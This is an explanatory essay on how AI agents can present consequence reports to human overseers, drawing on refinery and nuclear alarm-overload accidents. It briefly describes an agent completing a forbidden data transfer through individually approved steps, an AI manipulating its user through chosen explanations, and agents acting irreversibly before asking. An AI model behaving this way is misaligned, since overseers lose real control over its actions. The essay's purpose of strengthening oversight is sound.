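# Designing consequence reports that human overseers of AI plans can process

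## What a consequence report is and where the proposal comes from

A consequence report lists the largest expected effects of an AI system's plan. The system submits the report to a person, the overseer, before it acts, and the overseer approves, changes or rejects the plan. Some entries are only for information. An entry that needs the overseer's decision is called a flag.

The idea has become practical because AI agents (systems that run commands, send messages and change files on someone's behalf) now do long jobs largely by themselves, while people are still responsible for the results. An AI that examines a large plan carefully can easily find five hundred effects. An overseer can think about each of five flags, but will skim five hundred or stop reading. So somebody has to decide which effects to flag, in what order, and how many flags to allow. Engineers who design alarms for refineries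 and power stations have worked on much the same problem for decades.

### The council example

Take an invented case. A city council pays benefits to 40,000 households, and its contract with the company that keeps the payment records is about to end. The council asks an AI to move the records to a new supplier. The AI draws up a plan: copy the records, run the old and new systems side by side for two weeks, switch payments to the new system, close the old one. The overseer is the council's head of benefits, who must approve the plan before the first record moves. With the plan comes a list of 60 expected consequences. Among them are these:

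- About 600 households will receive one payment up to three days late, because the new system rejects the format of their bank details.
- The old supplier will delete its copy of the records 30 days after the switch, and from then on the council cannot go back.
- The new supplier's support staff will be able to read recipients' names, addresses and bank details.
- Calls to the benefits helpline will rise by a fifth for two weeks.
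- Eighty-five council employees will need new passwords.
- A monthly spreadsheet for the finance department will have its columns in a different order.

The council, the plan and all the figures are invented for illustration. At this stage the 60 entries are only consequences, and nobody has decided which of them should be flags. The deletion of the old records fairly obviously deserves more of the overseer's time than the spreadsheet columns do.

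### Approving steps, reading logs and assessing risks

In plan-level oversight, a person approves a whole plan before it starts. Today's agents more often use action-level approval, in which the agent stops before a step, such as a single command, and waits for a yes. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most approval prompts in current products are a raw command on a single line. The richest displays, such as an outline of the plan, appear in the approvals that users see least often.

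It is hard to tell from a command what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but allows any code in the script to run. Under action-level approval, the council's head of benefits would see a request to run an export script and would probably approve it, without learning about the 600 late payments.

Even a precise permission prompt can omit information the overseer needs. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe an agent told to send an outside auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and, some steps later, asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The user has allowed the tool and approved the recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. The breach lies in how the file was made, which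 the prompt does not show.

An activity log records what the agent has done in chronological order, and leaves the reader to work out which earlier steps bear on the present one. Hossain and colleagues measured how much such a log helps. They gave 80 unpaid volunteers 12 requests each, half of them harmless and half forbidden by the user's instructions, and varied what the screen showed with each request. Volunteers who saw a conventional prompt approved 55.0% of the forbidden requests. Those whose prompt also gave the exact details of the action approved 43.3%, and those who had these details plus the user's original instructions and a chronological log approved 32.5%. Those who saw a statement of the combined consequence, based on the same facts as the log, approved 24.2%.

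Most of the improvement came from having more information, and about half of that part came from the exact details of the action alone. The study doesn't settle whether stating the consequence works better than listing the events. After statistical adjustment, the consequence statement did better by 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 3.8 points worse to 19.7 points better. Decisions also took longer with the added information, with a median of 39 seconds for the log and 33 for the consequence statement, compared with 16 for the conventional prompt. Because the volunteers judged one pending action at a time, the study supports consequence reports for whole plans only indirectly.

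A general risk assessment also differs from a consequence report. It covers a system or a type of activity, such as councils outsourcing payment records, and describes what can go wrong, how likely that is and how bad it would be. It can be written before anyone has a plan, and nobody has to act on it. A consequence report covers one plan, with that plan's dates and numbers. It includes effects that are certain, such as the new passwords, as well as those that are only possible. The AI waits for a human decision on the report before it carries out the plan.

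One reason to have people decide on plans rather than individual actions is the number of actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that people cannot approve every action as agents' chains of action grow longer, and it recommends decisions at defined points according to risk and reversibility. People also seem to engage more with plans, at least in software work. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the coding agent Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it presents and 3% of its permission prompts, though plans may simply offer more to disagree with.

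*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a person who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a low-level error in carrying it out. For example, the head of benefits may approve a sound plan and the agent may still type the wrong account number. Other checks are therefore still needed during execution, and software will have to do most of them. The paper also stresses that if the agent has already done something irreversible by the time it asks, the person has only been notified and controls nothing. A consequence report that arrives after the old supplier has deleted its records can only tell the overseer what happened.

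### Yudkowsky's proposal

People wanted an AI that would explain a plan's consequences and leave the action to them before today's agents existed. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for what he called tool AI. *Tools versus agents* quotes a definition in which a tool calculates the best action and then summarises it for the user, with its likely intermediate outcomes and the main alternatives. An agent would calculate the same action and execute it.

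Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* that the reporting "isn't exactly a trivial step". The true explanation for a pawn move by the chess computer Deep Blue is a search tree of billions of possible continuations, which nobody can read. If the designers respond by making "be understandable" part of the AI's goal, the AI starts to choose its explanations for their effect on the listener, which is a new danger.

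Yudkowsky nevertheless included reports to the user in his later work on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles that has since closed. The Arbital article *Task-directed AGI* describes a hypothetical artificial general intelligence, an AI with abilities at least as broad as a person's, that carries out a series of orders from people. Each order is limited in scope and can be completed with a bounded amount of effort. A "sovereign", by contrast, is an AI that pursues long-term goals by its own judgement. One advantage of a task-directed AGI is that it can ask its user questions before and during the work.

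It is hard to get such an AI to do the task and little else. In Yudkowsky's stock example, someone orders an AI to paint all cars pink, but doesn't want it to build self-replicating paint machines that carry on after the last car. Teaching the AI every effect that people would regard as bad would be difficult, because that category is enormous and depends on human values throughout. Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, which Yudkowsky wrote in March 2016, suggests that "big" may be a much simpler idea than "bad". An AI that avoids all big effects, or checks them with the user, would therefore also avoid or check the big bad ones.

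Arbital's *Low impact* tries to make "big" exact. Let $\pi_0$ be the policy of doing nothing and $\pi_k$ the plan under consideration, and let $o$ stand for the resulting state of the world. The impact of the plan is then the expected distance between the two outcomes:

$$\text{impact}(\pi_k) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\lVert (o \mid \pi_0) - (o \mid \pi_k) \rVert\,\big]$$

A measure of the size of a plan's effects gives a low score to a plan that leaves the world much as it would have been anyway, and the AI prefers low scores. An AI that cures cancer then has a reason to kill as many people as it saves, because that keeps the death rate where it was. To prevent this, the designers have to exempt effects that are part of curing cancer, such as patients noticing that they are well, hospitals losing income and the population growing, but not the effects of a cure that spreads and consumes the biosphere.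 Telling acceptable effects from unacceptable ones requires the value judgement that measuring size was supposed to make unnecessary.

The consequence report is a fallback. If designers cannot safely order the AI to minimise its impact, the page suggests, a sound measure of impact could still alert the operators to every large effect, "sorted by size of impact", and so determine which features of a plan the AI should ask about. People would then judge whether those effects are good or bad. Yudkowsky put the whole idea most briefly around the end of 2015, in a discussion with the AI researcher Paul Christiano beneath the page on task-directed AI: avoid affecting things needlessly, and "tell me about the large effects you do expect so I can check". In the working cycle he sketched there, the AI receives a short-term objective, describes its plan and the probable consequences for people to check,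 and then acts. The people observe the results and make their next request.

For the council, this means two filters. If the AI could make its import easier by rewriting the council's entire address register, it should find another way without involving anyone, because the task doesn't need such a large side effect. The head of benefits then receives the consequences that remain, which are the late payments, the deletion of the old records and the new supplier's access to bank details.

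Yudkowsky expected the arrangement to produce "needless checks" and needlessly avoided effects. He accepted this waste because he thought an AI that could be trusted to act without such checks would, more likely than not, be far harder to build. Christiano doubted that human involvement on this scale could stay practical.

The same pages leave the central design questions open. Arbital lists querying the user as a subtopic of task-directed AI, and mentions "prioritizing what to query, not manipulating the user" as standard difficulties. A comment evidently by Yudkowsky, on the LessWrong copy of *Low impact*, shows how serious the problem of prioritizing is. In its example, ten checkers can each do 4 detailed checks and 40 quick ones a day without getting sloppy, for a total of 440. If the AI predicts a catastrophic effect but ranks it thousandth by estimated danger, nobody checks it, and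 the catastrophe happens even though it was on the list.

An AI that understood people better would have a shorter list of consequences to report. Arbital's *Do-What-I-Mean hierarchy* starts with an AI that has no grasp of human intentions. Its user has to check every effect separately and may need to veto a cancer cure that kills the patient. An AI further up the scale knows roughly what people care about, and one further still can report only where its forecast differs from what the user expects. The page warns that when the AI is almost always right, its user may stop checking attentively.

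Yudkowsky observes in *User manipulation* that an AI that works from instructions will by default foresee more success when the instructions are easy, so it has some reason to steer the person who gives them. In his later restatement in fiction, which a reader reposted as *corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan*, a component separate from the planner answers the question about long-range effects, and its answers never feed back into the search for a plan.

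### Why control rooms are a useful comparison

No one has yet used consequence reports of this kind for years and published what went wrong. The closest experience comes from people who supervise other automatic systems. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) draws on decades of research on that kind of supervision to argue that current agents wear down the people who oversee them.

Control rooms in refineries, chemical works and power stations are an especially good comparison for overseeing AI plans. A handful of operators supervise a process too large to watch directly. They depend on alarms, which signal an abnormal condition that calls for a timely response, and a big plant can produce a great many. Nearly all of them concern something minor. Very occasionally, one is the first sign of an explosion, and the operator who has to notice it has spent months dealing with minor alarms.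 An overseer of AI plans faces a similar temptation to assume that today's list of consequences is like yesterday's.

The main difference is that an alarm reports a measurement, while a flag reports a prediction. If an alarm indicates that the liquid in a tank has passed a certain mark, an operator who doubts the sensor can read another gauge or send a colleague to look. The head of benefits can't check the 600 late payments this way because they haven't happened yet. Anyone who doubts the AI's forecast can examine only the data and reasoning behind it.

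## What control-room accidents show about overload

An operator who doubts a gauge can compare it with another only if there is time. Overload means having more items to assess than the available time allows. Suppose $n$ items need an average of $t$ seconds each, and $m$ people share the work over a period of $T$ seconds. They are overloaded when

$$n\,t > m\,T$$

This is a simplification, since people have other work and some items take far longer than others. But it shows that how many flags are too many depends on the time available to review them. The council's head of benefits could work through 60 flags in a free day, but would have only 20 seconds for each in the twenty minutes before a meeting.

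An alarm flood is a period in which alarms arrive faster than the operator can handle them. Engineers often set the threshold at ten alarms in ten minutes. The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011), a briefing note for industrial companies, gives that figure as the recommended peak, following the guide of EEMUA, a British association of equipment users. The threshold is based on the number of alarms, regardless of how much work each one causes. An experienced operator may need only a few seconds to understand a dozen alarms caused by one stopped pump, while five unrelated alarms can be too many. Overload also differs from habituation, in which people respond less and less to a repeated signal even when they have time to read it.

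According to the Energy Institute, control-room operators who face as few as ten alarms a minute in an emergency soon abandon the alarm list and try to solve the problem without it. An overseer with too many flags could likewise stop reading them and judge a plan by its summary or by how well the last plan went.

### The explosion at Milford Haven

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, still uses a 1994 accident to explain why alarms need careful design. HSE notes that staff at Texaco's refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, faced a barrage of alarms for five hours before an explosion.

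HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* describes an accident that began on the morning of Sunday 24 July, when a severe electrical storm disturbed several parts of the plant. Lightning started a fire at the unit that first distils the crude oil, and the staff shut that unit down. During the morning they also shut down every unit of the neighbouring cracking plant except the catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into petrol and lighter products.

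The cracker's debutaniser is a tall column that separates butane and other light gases from petrol. Pumps kept pushing liquid into this column while its outlet valve was shut, but the control system showed the valve as open. Once the column was full, the liquid could escape only through the pressure relief system, which leads to the flare, the tall chimney where a refinery burns off unwanted gas.

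Gas on its way to the flare passes through a large vessel, the knock-out drum, where any liquid settles out. Pumps once emptied this drum automatically and quickly into a waste tank. Years before the accident, the company changed the system to return the liquid slowly to the process, which wasted less oil and saved reprocessing costs. Marsh (2020), in *Flare Knockout Drum Outlet Line Rupture*, adds that the staff were trying to restart a gas compressor amid the alarms while this slower system was in use. The drum overfilled, and liquid entered an outlet pipe designed only for gas. Corrosion had weakened the pipe, and it broke at a bend.

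About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped, reached an ignition source 110 metres away and exploded about five hours after the storm first upset the plant. The explosion injured 26 people. Nobody died, which Marsh attributes to very few people being on site on a Sunday afternoon. The refinery stayed shut for nine weeks and needed another nine to return to full capacity.

The false valve indication alone caused much of the damage, because an operator who believes the outlet is open has little reason to look for a blockage there. In a consequence report, the AI should therefore separate safeguards it has tested from those it has only ordered. For example, the head of benefits can put more trust in the statement "Both payment systems will run side by side" if someone has already run them that way for a day.

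The operators could still have discovered the blockage by comparing how much liquid was entering the column with how much was leaving. This was difficult because none of their screens gave an overview of the process. Marsh concludes that control displays should include this comparison. An overseer who reads flags one at a time might similarly approve three modest delays without noticing that all three affect the same households.

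Then there was the number of alarms. HSE's full investigation report, published in 1997, counts 275 in the last 10.7 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.3 seconds. Two operators had to deal with them. Even if they had divided the alarms perfectly, each alarm would have had

$$\frac{2 \times 642\ \text{seconds}}{275} \approx 4.7\ \text{seconds}$$

of one person's attention, and in that time the operator had to read it, acknowledge it, understand it and decide what to do. The rate was more than two and a half times the one at which, by the Energy Institute's account, operators give up on the list. The same division can be done for a consequence report before anyone receives it. If the result is a few seconds per flag, approval will tell nobody whether the overseer has considered the plan.

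The alarms' priority levels gave the operators little help in choosing among them. Engineers had set up about 2,040 alarms in the control system and marked 87% of them as high priority, while the guidance that the Energy Institute cites recommends about 5%. An operator who learned that an alarm was high priority could rule out only the remaining 13%. The head of benefits would have the same problem if an AI marked 52 of the council's 60 consequences as urgent.

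About 25 minutes before the explosion, the control system raised an important alarm, for a high liquid level in the flare drum, and apparently nobody saw it. The accident's best-known figure, 275 alarms, covers only the last 10.7 minutes. That period began some 14 minutes after the flare-drum alarm, so those 275 alarms cannot explain why it was missed. HSE's description of a five-hour barrage makes it likely, though, that the alarm list was already crowded.

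### Whether better alarms would have prevented it

The argument for blaming the alarms rests on those 25 minutes, and this much of it is sound. The flare-drum alarm identified the vessel that was about to overflow, early enough for somebody to act. An operator would have been much more likely to notice it if there had been fewer alarms, or if the few dangerous ones had been set apart from the rest.

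But noticing the alarm would not have emptied the drum. After the company's modification, someone had to change over valves by hand to remove liquid quickly, and the staff had no written procedure for this. An operator who saw the alarm would have had to know about the modification, work out which valves to move, and get somebody to move them during an emergency. The pumps would then have had to remove liquid faster than it was arriving. Under the original design, the drum would have started to empty at the high rate automatically.

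The operators could also have taken the simpler step of shutting the cracker down and stopping the feed to the column. HSE lists the attempts to keep the unit running, when it should have been shut down, among the failures that led to the accident, and connects this failure with emergency procedures and training. An alarm from the flare drum might have persuaded the operators to shut down, but the staff had already seen hours of abnormal behaviour without doing so, and nobody can say whether one more signal would have changed their minds.

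Alarm overload is one of four critical factors in Marsh's analysis. The others are the stuck valve with its false indication, the modified pumping system and the corroded pipe that was never meant to carry liquid. Fixing any of those three would have interrupted the sequence where the operators' attention mattered less. Better alarms would have improved the two operators' chance of interrupting it themselves, but that chance may still have been small because they had no written procedure.

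HSE's investigators drew much the same conclusion. They recommended limiting alarms to the number an operator can effectively monitor and making the safety-critical ones easy to tell from the rest. They also concluded that ultimate safety should not rest on an operator's response to an alarm. For the council, the head of benefits should see a flag about the deletion of the old records, and software should also block the deletion until the totals in the two systems match, so that the council still has its records if the flag goes unread.

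HSE's current principles also require that every alarm have a defined response and sound early enough for the operator to carry it out before the condition gets worse. The flare-drum alarm may have sounded early enough, but it had no defined response, and a clearer display would not have changed that.

Flags can fail in the same way. "The old supplier will delete its copy after 30 days" describes a worrying problem without giving the head of benefits a decision to make. A usable flag would include an option, such as paying the supplier to keep the copy for another 60 days, and the council's deadline for choosing it.

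### Three Mile Island

Fifteen years before Milford Haven, a flood of alarms accompanied the worst accident at an American nuclear power station. Shortly after 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, pumps stopped feeding water to the steam generators of the second reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania. With less heat leaving the reactor, the cooling water inside it grew hotter and expanded. A relief valve opened to let off the pressure, as designed, and the reactor shut itself down eight seconds after the first pump stopped.

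Five seconds later the relief valve should have closed, but it stuck open, and cooling water began to drain out of the reactor. A light on the control panel showed only that the electric power that had opened the valve was off. This meant that the valve had been instructed to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. Fifteen years later, the operators at Milford Haven also trusted a wrong indication of a valve's position.

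A hundred alarms went off within minutes. Craig Faust, one of the two operators at the controls, later told investigators that he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away: "It wasn't giving us any useful information." The operators also missed two lights showing that valves on the emergency water lines were closed. A maintenance tag covered one, and nobody knows why they overlooked the other. Faust found the closed valves after eight minutes and opened them. The delay had no significant effect on the outcome, though it distracted the crew from the leak.

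Overload can't be the whole explanation, because the crew had many chances to find the leak after the first rush was over and still missed it. At 4:11 an alarm signalled high water in the sump at the bottom of the reactor building, which clearly indicated a leak. The drain pipe below the relief valve was also hot. According to one emergency procedure, a temperature of 200°F (93°C) there meant an open valve, but the pipe had been running close to that for some time because of a small leak, and the supervisor, William Zewe, had seen it go slightly higher. The recorded temperatures that morning reached 285°F, but Zewe remembered readings of about 230°F and put them down to heat left over from the valve's brief opening.

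Zewe had seen the temperature and found a harmless explanation for it. An overseer can do the same with a flag that gives only the forecast. "Six hundred late payments, compared with about 40 in a normal month" is harder to dismiss than "some late payments", because the overseer doesn't have to remember what is normal.

The operators' training did more harm than the noise. Their instructors had taught them never to let the cooling system fill completely with water, because pressure then becomes hard to control. Steam was forming in the reactor and pushing water into a connected tank, the pressuriser. The operators saw the water level in the tank rising and concluded that the system held too much water. When emergency pumps started automatically to replace the leaking water, Edward Frederick, the other operator at the controls, switched one off and cut the other back to a trickle. More than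 a third of the reactor's cooling water escaped in the first 100 minutes.

Frederick paid close attention to an accurate reading and acted on it promptly, but he misunderstood what it meant. Reducing the number of alarms would not have corrected that misunderstanding. An overseer who assumes that a migration only moves records can misread a short, accurate list of flags just as badly, so a flag should describe how the effect happens as well as its size.

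The operators closed a backup valve at 6:22, two hours and 22 minutes after the relief valve had opened. By then the water had fallen below the top of the reactor's core, and the damage continued after the leak had stopped. Accounts differ on why the operators closed the valve. A representative of the reactor's manufacturer had asked during a telephone call whether it was shut. Frederick testified that a supervisor arriving for the next shift had suggested closing it, and also that the crew did so because they could think of nothing else to try. In two of these three accounts, the prompt came from someone who had not spent the night forming a theory of what was wrong. This is weak evidence, but it gives some reason to show a plan with severe consequences to a second person who had no part in preparing it.

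### Buncefield

In the early hours of 11 December 2005, a tank overflowed at the Buncefield oil depot north of London without a flood of alarms. The alarms that should have stopped the overflow never sounded. The depot's regulators, HSE and the Environment Agency, act together as the Competent Authority for major industrial hazards. They published their account of the causes, *Buncefield*, in 2011, after the criminal trials had ended.

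At 6:50 p.m., petrol began flowing by pipeline into Tank 912, which could hold six million litres. A gauge displayed the level in the control room, and three alarms were set to sound as its reading passed successive marks. At 3:05 the next morning, the gauge stuck below all three marks, so none of the alarms could sound as the petrol kept rising.

The tank had a separate high-level switch that should have shut the pipeline's valves automatically and sounded a final alarm, but it did not work either. A padlock had to hold the switch's test lever in the working position. The firm that installed the switch seems to have thought the padlock was there to prevent tampering, and left it off. At 5:37 petrol began to spill from vents in the roof. A cloud of vapour spread until it was about 360 metres across, and just after 6:01 it exploded. More than 40 people were injured, nobody died, and the fire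 burned for five days.

The supervisors habitually relied on "working to alarms", waiting for an alarm before attending to a tank instead of following its level themselves. Each of the eight used the alarms differently, and when storage space was short they sometimes let the level rise past even the highest of the three alarm levels. Somebody watching the display for Tank 912 might have wondered why the level had stood still for two and a half hours during a delivery. But the screen could fully show only one tank at a time, and that night the window for Tank 912 was at or near the back of a stack.

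Cutting alarms might have helped at Milford Haven, but it would have done nothing here. It might even have done harm, because people who receive a few reliable signals tend to stop looking for anything else. Similarly, the better an AI selects the flags in a consequence report, the more the head of benefits will assume that anything unflagged is fine. The report should therefore list what the AI could not check, such as bank details that the new supplier has not yet loaded.

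The gauge had stuck 14 times since the tank returned to service at the end of August. Supervisors could often free it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle again, so they did not always record the fault. The operations manager didn't know how often it happened. The Competent Authority counts the poor recording of faults among the most important causes of the accident. An equivalent record for an AI's forecasts would list each predicted effect beside what actually happened, including small errors that someone corrected without reporting them.

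Software could also have caught the contradiction. Later versions of the gauging system could raise an alarm when the measured level did not fit the filling data, and the Competent Authority thinks this might have alerted the supervisors in time. They would have struggled to make the comparison themselves because they could not see the flow rate in the pipeline that fed the tank. Nobody told them when it rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour shortly before the explosion. Software should check an AI's forecasts in the same way. If the plan moves 40,000 households but the forecast effects on payments cover only 38,000, software can find the gap more reliably than a reader can.

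Buncefield also complicates the advice that HSE drew from Milford Haven. The depot had a safeguard that needed no response from an operator, but the staff's periodic tests left it liable to fail because no one secured the lever afterwards. The control screen also displayed a red emergency stop button that had never been connected, and several supervisors did not know this. The council should therefore test its block on deleting the records, and its method for returning to the old system, before the head of benefits relies on either in approving the plan.

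People at Buncefield were overloaded in the ordinary sense of having too much to do. They worked 12-hour shifts, sometimes 84 hours in seven days, with no fixed breaks. On the night of the accident, they appear to have been confused about which pipeline was filling which tank. A calculation of an overseer's time that counts only the flags would miss this kind of load, because the head of benefits also has a department to run.

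### The floods that ended harmlessly

We cannot conclude from Milford Haven and Three Mile Island that alarm floods greatly increase the risk of a disaster, because investigators seldom study the floods that end safely.

Accident reports alone can't show whether alarm floods raise the risk of an accident, because they leave out the disturbances that ended safely. Suppose, as an invented example, that a group of plants has 1,000 serious disturbances, ten of which end in accidents, and that investigators find an alarm flood in six of the ten. If 600 of the 1,000 disturbances brought a flood, the risk was 1% both with a flood (six in 600) and without one (four in 400). The ten reports would be the same if only 200 disturbances had brought a flood, but the risk would then have been six times as high with a flood (3%) as without one (0.5%).

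Alarm floods are common. A note from the Energy Institute compares the recommended peak of ten alarms in ten minutes with actual peaks of 180 in petrochemical plants, 220 in oil and gas, and 350 in power generation. Milford Haven's 275 alarms in 10.7 minutes equal about 257 in ten minutes, which is high for a refinery but below the figure for power generation. The note doesn't state how many plants these figures cover or what followed the peaks, but most such peaks cannot have preceded an explosion.

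The same note also cites the Longford gas plant in Australia, where explosions killed two people in 1998. Investigators found that the operators routinely ignored alarms. They had 300 to 400 a day, more than double the 144 that the guidance recommends, and 8,500 during one incident. If the counts are comparable, though, Longford had fewer alarms on a normal day than typical plants that had no explosion, since the actual averages in the note's table run from 900 to 2,000 a day.

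Even with complete records, it would be hard to tell whether alarm floods contribute to accidents. A storm that disturbs half a refinery sets off hundreds of alarms and also makes an explosion more likely, so alarm floods and accidents would occur together even if the alarms distracted nobody. To isolate the effect of the alarms, researchers have to give operators the same disturbance with different numbers of alarms, which they can do in a simulator.

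Hindsight adds to the problem, because anyone who reads about Milford Haven today knows that the flare-drum alarm was the one that mattered. On the day, most of the system's alarms were ranked high-priority, as this one was, and the operators had no way of knowing which vessel the investigation would later focus on. The accident files also leave out operators elsewhere who picked the right alarm out of a flood and shut the plant down.

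Some of the recommendations hold despite these problems. An alarm needs a defined response because its purpose is to prompt one, and one accident is enough to show what happens without it. One accident is also enough to show that an indicator can display a valve as open when it is shut. A numerical limit needs more evidence, because it depends on how performance changes as the number rises, and accidents don't show this. For consequence reports, organisations could avoid part of this gap in the evidence by keeping every report, including those for plans that went well, with its flags, the time the overseer spent on it and the eventual outcome.

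## Which consequences deserve a flag

The council's AI has listed 60 consequences, and somebody has to decide which to flag for the head of benefits. Engineers make a similar choice when they decide which conditions in a plant should set off an alarm. The best-known guidance on how to choose is in three documents.

### The alarm standards

The oldest is EEMUA 191, a guide that the equipment users' association EEMUA first published in 1999 with help from HSE. The fourth edition, *Alarm Systems* (2024), includes checklists, questionnaires for operators and a procedure for reviewing alarms. EEMUA says trainers in the rail and nuclear industries have also used the guide.

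The International Society of Automation (ISA) issued the standard ISA-18.2 in 2009, and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) adapted it in 2014 as IEC 62682. ISA based its 2016 revision on the IEC text, and the second edition of IEC 62682, *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), adopts some changes from that revision. Both organisations also tried to stay consistent with EEMUA's guide. The three documents agree on the basics, but because their writers borrowed from one another, this agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate inquiries would be.

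exida's *When is an alarm not an alarm?*, an article from a safety engineering firm, quotes the definition that ISA and IEC share. The signal must be meant for the operator and report a problem "requiring a timely response". A message that is only for information is therefore not an alarm, and neither is one meant for a maintenance technician. The Institution of Chemical Engineers' slides, IChemE's *Alarm Management Practical Guide* (2021), quote an EEMUA definition that doesn't mention a response, but they give the same advice: show operators only alarms that are linked to a response.

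A signal is an alarm only if it has a defined response. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* counts the operator's response as part of any alarm that a company relies on to prevent a major accident.

Guides to alarm design differ on what counts as a response. The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate's *Principles for alarm system design* (2001), written for offshore platforms, accepts a purely mental response, in which the operator only thinks about the information. *Alarm Rationalization and Implementation*, from the control-system maker Rockwell Automation, requires a stated corrective action, and pressing the button to acknowledge the alarm does not qualify. For AI plans, a mental response should count only if it could change the overseer's decision. Otherwise every consequence would deserve a flag, because an overseer can think about any of them.

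Under these definitions, a flag fits exida's description of a prompt better than that of an alarm. A prompt is a notification that needs a timely response, such as granting an authorisation, as part of normal operation. The difference matters because a plant carries on towards an accident if the operator ignores an alarm, whereas the AI waits if the head of benefits ignores the report. The danger is that the head of benefits approves the plan without having considered the flag, so "doing nothing" about a flag means approving the plan as it stands.

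### How engineers review an alarm

In rationalization, a team decides whether each candidate alarm should exist. ISA's *Alarm Identification and Rationalization* (2016) describes how the team compares every candidate with the criteria in the company's "alarm philosophy", a document that sets out what its alarms are for. Rockwell Automation divides the work into nine steps, and a candidate can be rejected at any of the first four. The alarm for a high liquid level in the flare drum at Milford Haven illustrates these steps well.

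The team first checks that the alarm is valid, meaning that the condition is abnormal, an operator has to act on it, and no other alarm already reports it. Liquid should not build up in a flare drum, so this candidate passes. A second alarm at a higher level in the same drum would be acceptable only if it had a different cause or consequence, or required a different action.

Next, the team works out the consequence of doing nothing. Rockwell Automation requires this consequence to be immediate and direct, and not to depend on a further failure. If nobody empties the flare drum, liquid enters a pipe designed only for gas, so the candidate passes this test too.

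This requirement needs changing for plans. Deleting the council's old records harms nobody unless the new copy turns out to be faulty. Control-room engineers can often leave out an alarm for a condition that does harm only if something else fails, because the second failure can have its own alarm. A later warning would not help the council, since the old records would already be gone. A consequence report should therefore treat the loss of a safeguard as a consequence in its own right.

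The third step is to write down the likely causes, the other readings that would confirm the alarm is real, and the corrective action. If the team cannot name an action, the candidate fails. The flare-drum alarm would have failed because the staff had no written procedure for emptying the drum quickly. But the company could not then have simply deleted the alarm. The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate gives it as an example of an alarm that should always be in view. A review team would have had to get the procedure written or the automatic pumping restored.

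The fourth step concerns time. The available time runs from the alarm to the last moment at which the operator's action still prevents the consequence. The operator has to notice the alarm, confirm it and act within that time:

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{confirm}} + t_{\text{act}} \le t_{\text{available}}$$

If an operator could not respond to an alarm in time, engineers should automate the response instead of creating the alarm. In Rockwell Automation's example scheme, a condition that could kill someone and leaves less than five minutes to respond is not a valid alarm, and the engineers have to redesign it.

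Candidates that pass all four steps receive a priority and technical settings. The team enters them in a master database with the reasons for each decision, and records why it rejected the others. Many companies lack such records. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) notes that the reason for an alarm in an existing plant is often unclear. Without recorded reasons, a later team can't tell whether an earlier team rejected a candidate or overlooked it.

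The review is slow work for four or five people, including operators from different shifts, but the alarms they approve can stay in service for years. The council gets a new list of consequences with every plan and cannot assemble a team to discuss 60 entries each time. It can instead have a team write the criteria, which the AI then applies to each plan, giving a written reason for every entry.

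The team can test its criteria on old reports. The IChemE Safety Centre suggests working out how alarms from the past month or year would have looked with the proposed changes in place. The council could likewise check which past flags its new criteria would have removed, and whether any of those had led someone to change a plan. It will have no such history for its first plans. New plants have the same problem, and ISA notes that some of their alarms may need a second review once people have experience running the plant.

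### A test for plans

The alarm standards don't cover AI plans, but their reasoning suggests a test. A consequence earns a flag if the overseer

1. could reasonably decide differently because of it,
2. has the knowledge and authority to do so, and
3. can act before it becomes irreversible.

Everything else goes into a record the overseer can search. The test is inferred from alarm practice, so an organisation should try it on past plans before relying on it.

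Deciding differently can mean rejecting the plan, changing it, postponing it or asking for more information first. "Reasonably" refers to what a competent person in the overseer's job might do, regardless of what this particular overseer has done in the past. Without that word, an overseer who approved everything would soon receive no flags.

The third condition is needed even though the overseer can prevent any effect of a plan by refusing to let it start. Some decisions can wait until the plan is under way, and people easily misjudge how long. The old supplier will delete its copy of the records 30 days after the switch, which seems to leave the head of benefits a month to arrange an extension. But if the council needs six weeks to change a contract, she or he has to decide at least 12 days before the switch. The flag should give both the decision deadline and the deletion date.

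An entry in the record contains the same forecast as a flag would, but the overseer doesn't have to respond to it. The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate distinguishes between filtering an alarm, which removes it from the whole system, and suppressing it, which keeps it off the main display but leaves it available in the detailed ones. It recommends suppression, because an alarm that needs no response now may still contain information about the state of the plant. It also wants operators to understand why the system suppresses some alarms, so that they can trust it. Each record entry should likewise include the reason it is not a flag. The head of benefits should be able to sort the entries by date or by the group of people affected, and turn any of them into a flag.

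### The council's 60 consequences

These are the results for the six consequences described at the start:

| Consequence | What the head of benefits could do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| About 600 households receive one payment up to three days late | Postpone the switch until the AI has converted their bank details, or pay them from the old system for another month | Flag |
| The old supplier deletes its copy of the records 30 days after the switch | Pay the supplier to keep the copy for another 60 days | Flag |
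| The new supplier's support staff can read recipients' names, addresses and bank details | Require the supplier to hide the bank details before any record moves | Flag |
| Helpline calls rise by a fifth for two weeks | Nothing that the helpline manager can't arrange alone | Record, with a notice to the helpline manager |
| Eighty-five employees need new passwords | Nothing, because the IT department issues them | Record, with a notice to the IT department |
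| The finance spreadsheet has its columns in a different order | Nothing, because the finance department can adjust | Record, with a notice to the finance department |

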